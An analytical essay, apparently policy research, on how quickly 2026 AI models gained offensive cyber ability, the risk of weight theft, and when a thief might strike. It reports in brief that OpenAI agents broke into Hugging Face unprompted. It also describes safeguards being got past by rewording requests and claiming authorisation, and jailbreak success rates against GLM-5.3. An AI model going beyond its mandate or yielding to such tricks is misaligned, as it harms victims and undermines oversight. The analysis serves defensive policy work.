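### How soon rivals caught up

Mythos Preview had a rival within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI counts the two models, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by late June a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Amodei had guessed in May that other labs were one to three months behind, which if anything overstated Anthropic's lead.

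A rival's closed model helps an attacker only if the attacker can use it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by July. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. So models of roughly this ability were on sale to the public within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement. But the testers had switched off safeguards that paying customers have to get past.

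Those safeguards have a mixed record. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When a model objected, the hacker reworded the request and said the work was authorised. Newer safeguards seem stronger, since simple tricks failed against the models in Anthropic's own tests in September. A thief still avoids the risk that the developer will notice a long search for flaws and close the account, which may matter more than avoiding refusals.

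### How far behind the open-weight models are

An open-weight model ends the head start more completely, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Testers usually measure its lag by finding the closed model that got similar scores and comparing the two release dates. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven months:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models it matched | Lag |
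|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's cyber ranges | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | the best of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap may have narrowed, but the ranges overlap and are based on only a few models.

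It is less clear whether any open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks for safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That put their release less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

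Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag implies otherwise, because it puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the hardest things Mythos Preview did but does them less often. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments think open-weight rivals are dangerous.

Other tests fit the idea that open-weight models reach a new ability early and become reliable later. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for about 20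 of the 41 flaws.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long tasks than to basic knowledge. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on the company's set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to do so. By October, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

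Defenders have already lost their head start against one kind of attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model used about $1,000 of computing to produce an attack that compromised six recent Firefox releases and could read the files of anyone who opened a particular web page. In a similar experiment in June, Mythos Preview's exploits had worked only on the browser's JavaScript engine. The experiments differ too much to rank the models, but an attacker no longer needs to steal a model to exploit the gap between Mozilla publishing a Firefox fix and sending it to users.

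Most forecasts of how long other developers would take to match Mythos Preview were too long. After the model was announced, Fox wrote in *5 Takes on Mythos* that open-weight models could realistically catch up in one to two years. In early June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Less than four months later, Anthropic judged GLM-5.3 to be comparable.

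Defenders' head start can also shrink without a new model release. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in wide use much better at hacking. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were generally available. Reproducing a published finding is easier than discovering it, because the searcher knows there is something to find. But the students who searched the Linux kernel also got large gains from better workflows.

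### What has leaked so far

Outsiders have already used Mythos Preview without permission. In April 2026, at least one group got in through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Tom's Hardware traced this intrusion, which is well established, to a chain of breaches at other companies. In June, the news site Semafor reported that a group linked to China may have had access to Mythos, but this remains an allegation.

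Neither report establishes that anyone stole the weights. An intruder with brief access could still run a search like Anthropic's of OpenBSD and keep the findings after the developer cut off that access. The intruder would need stolen weights to go on searching new software or to work from next month's patches.

Distillation falls between the two. An attacker sends a model many requests and trains another model on the answers, which copies some of the first model's ability without copying its file. Anthropic built a safeguard against this into Fable 5, released in June. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, when a request looked like distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, at first with no notice to the user. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

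### How developers and governments use the time

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. It began with 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic added around 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

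As the programme grew, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and installing the patches, because models were finding flaws faster than people could deal with them. Partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check code before release. Where patching is slower than finding flaws, help with patching matters more than the number of partners.

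In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security teams through its Cyber Verification Program, which checks who they are and what work they do. OpenAI runs a similar scheme and in November began offering trusted defenders a specialised model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 only two weeks before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that the American companies require.

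The US government has tried to get its own head start. In early June, the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the administration changed course in less than two weeks. On 12 June, Amazon told officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration applied export controls to Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not practically comply. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

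That ban kept the models from defenders for more than two weeks, but it would not have stopped a thief who already had a copy. Early sharing with the government has a similar weakness, because someone can steal a model while it waits for review. The wait helps defenders only if officials use it to get flaws fixed and the weights stay secure.

### The defenders left out

The main objection to restricted access is that it keeps out most of the people who need it. By June, Glasswing had about 200 partners, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The partners were at most one in a thousand of that group. Z.ai used this argument to justify publishing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report its view that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and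 that a few companies should not control them. Fox makes a similar point about middle powers, which lose access to an ability that may matter for their security.

The objection is weaker for widely used software. If Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a flaw, every customer benefits, including those with no access to the model, so a few hundred well-chosen partners can protect a much larger group. But those partners cannot search a hospital's own booking system or a small manufacturer's controllers. A thief who obtained that software could search it for flaws using a model that the hospital or manufacturer was not allowed to use.

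Wider access to the model would also help less than its supporters hope while maintainers remain overloaded, because another thousand organisations using it could overwhelm the same volunteers with more reports. Those organisations could still fix their own code, as some of Glasswing's partners have done.

Uren goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable. He thinks governments should improve the security of government and private systems to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Toner would agree that this time will come but still supports delaying it, since a few extra months are worth having if defenders use them.

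### Would a leak in April have mattered?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He had expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

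Then a wave of critical flaws in widely used software became public in October. Lambert still largely stands by the claim, but he is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" is too mild a word for a period of expensive, forced change. He adds that the harm had so far fallen mostly on companies that run large digital products, and that this could change.

GLM-5.3 is a useful comparison, but we can't tell from it what an April leak would have done. Defenders had been searching for flaws for almost five months when its weights came out. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox in April alone, and a leak that month would have given attackers a chance to exploit many of them first. We would expect a calm September whether the head start had worked or had never been needed.

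### How long weights need to stay secure

Protecting weights from a determined state is so hard that some people think it isn't worth trying. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage takes their case seriously in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars, so a state can afford to spend heavily on a target it values. Strict security also slows a company down, because fewer employees can work directly with the model and researchers may leave for a competitor. A company with rivals a few months behind couldn't accept a measure that halved the pace of its research.

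Brundage proposes that developers concentrate on protecting a model's weights well, rather than trying to protect all their technical secrets. Many of those secrets fit in a sentence or two, and employees carry them in their heads when they change jobs, so Brundage suspects that guarding most of them would cost too much. Weights are easier to guard because the file is large, at a few terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, and hardly anyone needs to touch it. Customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. A data centre could therefore let answers out while blocking the file, by requiring several people to approve any transfer and fitting each cable with equipment that passes only expected kinds of data.

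A large model takes longer to steal if the data centre limits how fast data can leave. If a thief could smuggle out only 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte file would take almost eight months, longer than the current lag of open-weight models. A busy service sends out data much faster than that in ordinary answers, so the limit would have to apply to traffic that the equipment does not recognise. A smaller model such as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, would take about two and a half months at the same precision.

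Brundage wants governments to share the cost of developing such protections, since the public bears much of the harm from a theft and the company may never pay for it. He also says not every model needs them. For software flaws, a developer could use the lag to decide which models do. Banerjee doubts that anyone would pay much for a model that open-weight models nearly match, but that doubt applies to a year-old model, not a month-old one.

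The stock model gives a rough idea of how much the protection helps. Suppose a thief steals the AI model in month 1, while other attackers wait for an equally good open-weight model. The other made-up numbers are the same as before, including three months of set-up and a search that finds 30% of the open flaws.

| Removal rate | Flaws the thief finds | Found after an open release in month 5 | In month 12 | In month 24 |
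|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,110 | 1,510 | 900 | 480 |
| 0.02 | 2,880 | 2,780 | 2,610 | 2,370 |

With a five-month lag and fast repair, the thief finds about 40% more flaws than attackers who wait for the open-weight model. With slow repair, the thief finds only 4% more, because defenders fix so few flaws during their head start that the open-weight model finds nearly everything the stolen one did. Both a longer lag and faster repair make the weights more valuable to a thief. At either repair speed, the thief can also use the flaws for four months before those attackers have any, an advantage the table leaves out.

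A five-month head start was enough for some software but far too short for the rest. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that defenders may have needed only a few weeks, but their examples are Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which control their own code. Owners of routers and company servers can take four to eight months just to install a patch. When GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, open-source maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

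On these figures, no single set of weights has to stay secret for very long, but a developer that releases a new model every few months will always have weights it needs to keep secret. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, they will match it in about March or April 2027. A thief who copied it in early December would be three to five months ahead of attackers who waited for an open-weight model to match it.

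## Whether a thief could turn flaws into attacks, and when it would strike

So far, attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI has found. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compared 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery with VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers have used, and found 14 of them (1.3%) on the list. In the same six months, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to the list for every 100 newly published flaws of any kind, so attackers showed no special interest in the ones AI had found.

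By 9 November, attackers had used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. A rate of 1.4% would give about six. But Garrity had counted only 126 such flaws in late July, so most of the 442 were probably less than four months old. For flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days.

Attacks overall have also grown slowly. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers used 23.4% of the listed flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025. That is about 116 flaws, including the zero-days, compared with roughly 130 in the second half of 2025 if the 28.9% share held throughout that year. We would expect this number to have risen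 if attackers had been finding many zero-days with AI.

These figures fit the view that theft adds little because attackers already have more flaws than they use. They also fit Chauvin's view that attackers lack the time to write exploits, so a model that writes them would make a large difference. The median time to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026, as Chauvin would expect. Part of that drop may come from the rise in new flaws, since more of the flaws available to attackers are now recent.

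### What the counts leave out

A flaw usually gets credited to AI because a defender found and reported it, so the counts measure how often attackers use flaws that defenders found. An attacker who finds a zero-day with AI has no reason to say so, and a thief's own discoveries would therefore be missing from the 1,061.

Lists of exploited flaws also miss quiet attacks. A spy who uses one flaw against one ministry leaves much less evidence than someone who attacks every machine in reach. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines on the internet to see who attacks them, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 listed flaws against those machines. CISA's official list included only 12 of those 61. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count of zero-days may be incomplete and may change as investigators discover past incidents.

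Most of Anthropic's findings are not public either. By November its ledger covered 19.4% of them, so an outside investigator could not have linked an attack that used one of the others to Anthropic's search.

The most important gap in this evidence is that few attackers had a comparable model. Garrity's report covers January to June, but Project Glasswing began in April and the main Microsoft and OpenAI bug-hunting programmes began in May, as The Next Web points out. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. The November count includes about ten weeks after that, but it covers only flaws that Anthropic had found. The low numbers are therefore good evidence that publishing more flaws does not automatically produce more attacks, but weak evidence about what a thief with Mythos Preview would have done.

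### Attackers who have used AI

Investigators have confirmed that attackers use AI, and the cases became more serious during 2026. In February, the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said only that AI companies had seen criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools to help with their operations.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. It bypassed the second login step of a popular open-source administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw and may have prevented the attack. Google's evidence that AI was involved includes textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score in the code.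 This is stronger evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, although Google has high confidence in both.

The same report describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks the group could not practically have built up so many exploits without AI.

The largest confirmed case involves PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Attackers were already using two of its flaws as zero-days in late August. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Three days later, an attacker whose exploits also seem to have come from language models began breaking into servers around the world. GreyNoise, which tracked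 the campaign, counts 440 compromised installations in 48 countries in *Agents Gone Wild*, including 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds. The victims totalled 395 organisations, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*.

In November, Google reported an attack system that ran without human involvement. Investigators found it on a server that its operator had left exposed, along with data stolen from victims. The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch, wrote exploits for the flaws it identified, and ran them. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating everything from finding the flaw to breaking in. Two months earlier, the team had said it had not seen such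 a system in use. Google did not disclose how many victims there were.

None of this required stolen weights. The November system used both commercial models and models running on the operator's own computers, and it worked on N-days. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says in Matthews (2026), *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, that most attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Google thinks N-days may be more efficient even for an attacker with a good model, because a patch leaves much less code to examine.

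A thief might reach the same conclusion and use the stolen model mainly on each month's patches. The date of the theft would then matter less.

### What a thief needs besides flaws

A thief also needs computing power, a way to reach the target, people to run the attack, and a motive. Current models supply some of these.

Criminals are constrained by computing power. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that Google found underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. One intruder set up AI services and high-performance computers inside a victim's cloud account, then looked for more chips. A thief could also run stolen weights in a victim's cloud account, but the victim or the cloud company might discover the copy.

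Some flaws are easier for an attacker to reach than others. Content management systems, the programs behind many websites, accounted for a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list in early 2026, partly because anyone on the internet can reach them. A flaw in a program that runs only inside a company's network is useless until the attacker gets in some other way. Models have become much better at taking over a network once an attacker is inside. In the PaperCut campaign, one break-in led to control of the victim's whole network within minutes.

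Models have taken over more of the operators' work than seemed likely at the start of the year. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large theft of passwords and keys in less than six hours. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and its models also broke into simulated networks. Given these cases, a thief's shortage of skilled staff is weak protection against short, simple attacks.

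It still offers some protection against longer ones. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, sophisticated operations. Google also says that fully automatic attacks are easier to detect for now because they leave a noisy trail.

Chauvin expects the biggest change for low- and medium-value targets, because a shortage of skilled attackers has protected them and AI agents would remove that protection. Chauvin thinks AI intrusions could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, and may remain a problem long after software flaws become scarce.

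The purpose has to come from the thief, and it largely determines when the attack happens.

### What a large search would cost

The table gives a rough estimate of the total cost by multiplying each published price by a thousand, about the number of open-source projects Anthropic had scanned by May.

| Task | Published price | Price for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough search of one large project (OpenBSD, Mythos Preview) | under $20,000 | under $20 million |
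| Quick search of one project (Echo's test, three models) | about $7–100 | about $7,000–100,000 |
| One Windows exploit written from a patch (Mythos Preview) | about $2,000 | about $2 million |
| One break-in to a simulated company network (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $168 | $168,000 |

Thoroughly searching a thousand projects and then writing a thousand exploits would therefore cost around $20 million. This estimate is probably too high, since most projects are smaller than OpenBSD. A quick search would cost under $100,000 but miss many more flaws. The thief would pay for hardware and electricity rather than the developer's prices, which could make the total higher or lower.

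For comparison, brokers now pay $7–9 million for a single top exploit, and Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars. So a large search is cheap for a state and possible for a rich criminal group. A smaller group could afford a thorough search of a few well-chosen projects.

The thief also doesn't have to pay experts to check each finding. The model can try to write an exploit for every one, and the thief can throw away the failures, though this takes more computing.

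### When to use a cyber weapon

Using an exploit may reveal it, but an unused exploit can also stop working when someone finds and fixes the flaw. Axelrod and Iliev modelled this choice long before language models could write exploits. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014), the attacker has a "resource", meaning some way of exploiting a particular target. Two probabilities describe it:

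- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker keeps it unused.

Each year the attacker sees how much is at stake, s, and knows only how likely various stakes are in later years. The best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If G(T) is the average gain from a use, and w is the value today of a dollar next year, the resource is worth:

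V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first part covers years when the attacker uses the resource, gains something and may keep it. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose that a roll of a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and that w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. An attacker who acts on any roll of 3 or more does so in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average. The value is then:

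V = (2/3 × 4.5) / (1 − 0.72 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 3 / 0.52 = 5.77

The best threshold is 3. Acting every year would give less, 5.47, and waiting for a 6 would give only 2.94. High persistence raises the threshold because waiting is safe. High stealth lowers it because the attacker can probably use the resource again.

One objection, from a University of Kent post, is that users of the model must guess some probabilities and measure things nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. That is a good reason not to trust any particular threshold, but the direction in which persistence and stealth shift the decision is more reliable.

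### Why defenders with the same model bring attacks forward

Persistence (P) used to be high. The private group whose exploits RAND studied would have lost a median of about 6% of its stock a year, which makes P about 0.94. Axelrod and Iliev cite even lower rediscovery rates for browser flaws and put P close to 1.

Defenders who search with the same model as the thief find many of the same flaws, which lowers P, the probability that a flaw survives for a year. In the stock model, P = e^(−12r), where r is the monthly removal rate. P is 0.30 when r is 0.10, as in a well-staffed project, and 0.89 when r is 0.01, as in a neglected one.

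The table shows the best thresholds for these values, with w = 0.9 and S equal to half of P, as in the paper's example. The last column uses stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 instead of 1 to 6, because a few events in international politics matter far more than the rest.

| Exploit | Persistence | Lowest stakes worth acting on, from 1 to 6 | From 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the group RAND studied | 0.94 | 3 | 16 |
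| For a flaw in a neglected project | 0.89 | 3 | 16 |
| For a flaw in a well-staffed project | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |

When persistence falls from 0.94 to 0.30, an attacker facing the more uneven stakes acts in five-sixths of years instead of a third, and the exploit's value drops from 27.1 to 12.3. Axelrod and Iliev predicted both effects, writing that more searching would lead attackers to use exploits sooner and would lower the price of exploits. Prices have risen since, so the best exploits may not yet have become that short-lived, or demand may have grown enough to outweigh the effect.

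Automatic attacks are noisy, which has the opposite effect because it reduces stealth. But stealth matters less when the exploit will probably be useless next year anyway. If S for the well-staffed project falls from 0.15 to 0.03, the threshold stays at 1 for even stakes and rises only from 2 to 4 for uneven stakes.

Exploits that combine several flaws stop working soonest. Suppose an exploit needs four flaws, as one of Mythos Preview's browser exploits did, and defenders remove each independently. If each flaw has a 94% chance of lasting a year, the exploit has a 78% chance. If each has a 30% chance, the exploit has less than a 1% chance. A thief with the model could sometimes replace a lost flaw with a spare one, but would still have good reason to use such an exploit within weeks.

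A thief who can find replacement flaws also has more reason to use each one early. Axelrod and Iliev's attacker has only one resource and may lose it for good by using it, but a thief with a model and thousands of open flaws loses little when defenders fix one, unless the attack reveals the theft.

### Why a state might still wait

Criminals have little reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev point out that someone who sells stolen card data gains about as much from an attack at one time as at another, so the best policy is to use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible. A criminal who stole a model would probably attack within weeks of getting it to work.

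A state may care most about a rare event such as a war. If such an event has a one in three chance of happening each year, the average wait is three years. An exploit with an annual persistence of 0.30 has only a 9% chance of lasting two years. The state could keep exploits that target neglected libraries and industrial controllers that never receive updates, and use shorter-lived ones before they stop working.

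The state could also use a perishable exploit early without doing visible damage. A patch does not remove spies already inside a network, so their access could last for years even if the flaw lasted only a few months. The theft would then lead to a wave of quiet break-ins soon afterwards, and a disruptive attack later, when the state had a reason for one.

Stuxnet depended on four zero-days, which suggests low persistence, but its makers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts that such a weapon will be used early, and Stuxnet apparently was. In another of their cases, Chinese military spies used their exploits steadily even when the stakes were moderate. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the spies expected the exploits to expire soon, or expected some victims not to notice for years.

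They also warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, since an attacker may be waiting. That warning applies to VulnCheck's counts, where a quiet year after a theft could mean that the thief had failed, or that it was a state that had already broken in and was waiting.

### What happens only once

The idea of a one-time window does not fit individual exploits very well, though it fits other parts of this process better. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. One attacker used the PaperCut flaws on 440 servers after the flaws were public. An exploit may work only once against a careful target that notices the attack, but it can keep working elsewhere until most owners have installed the patch.

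It fits the old flaws in well-maintained software better, because a thief who comes after defenders have repaired them cannot get them back.

A thief's strategic opportunity depends on having many open flaws, a lead over other attackers and an occasion that makes an attack worthwhile. The number of open flaws in well-maintained software probably peaked in 2026. Each theft of an unreleased model can give the thief a new lead, and whether an attack is worthwhile depends on politics.

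A thief who cannot stockpile flaws can keep the stolen model and search again when a crisis comes, though the old model will find far fewer flaws if defenders have been fixing them quickly. A state that expected quick fixes would do better to break into its targets' systems early and keep its access, or to steal a newer model shortly before it needed one.
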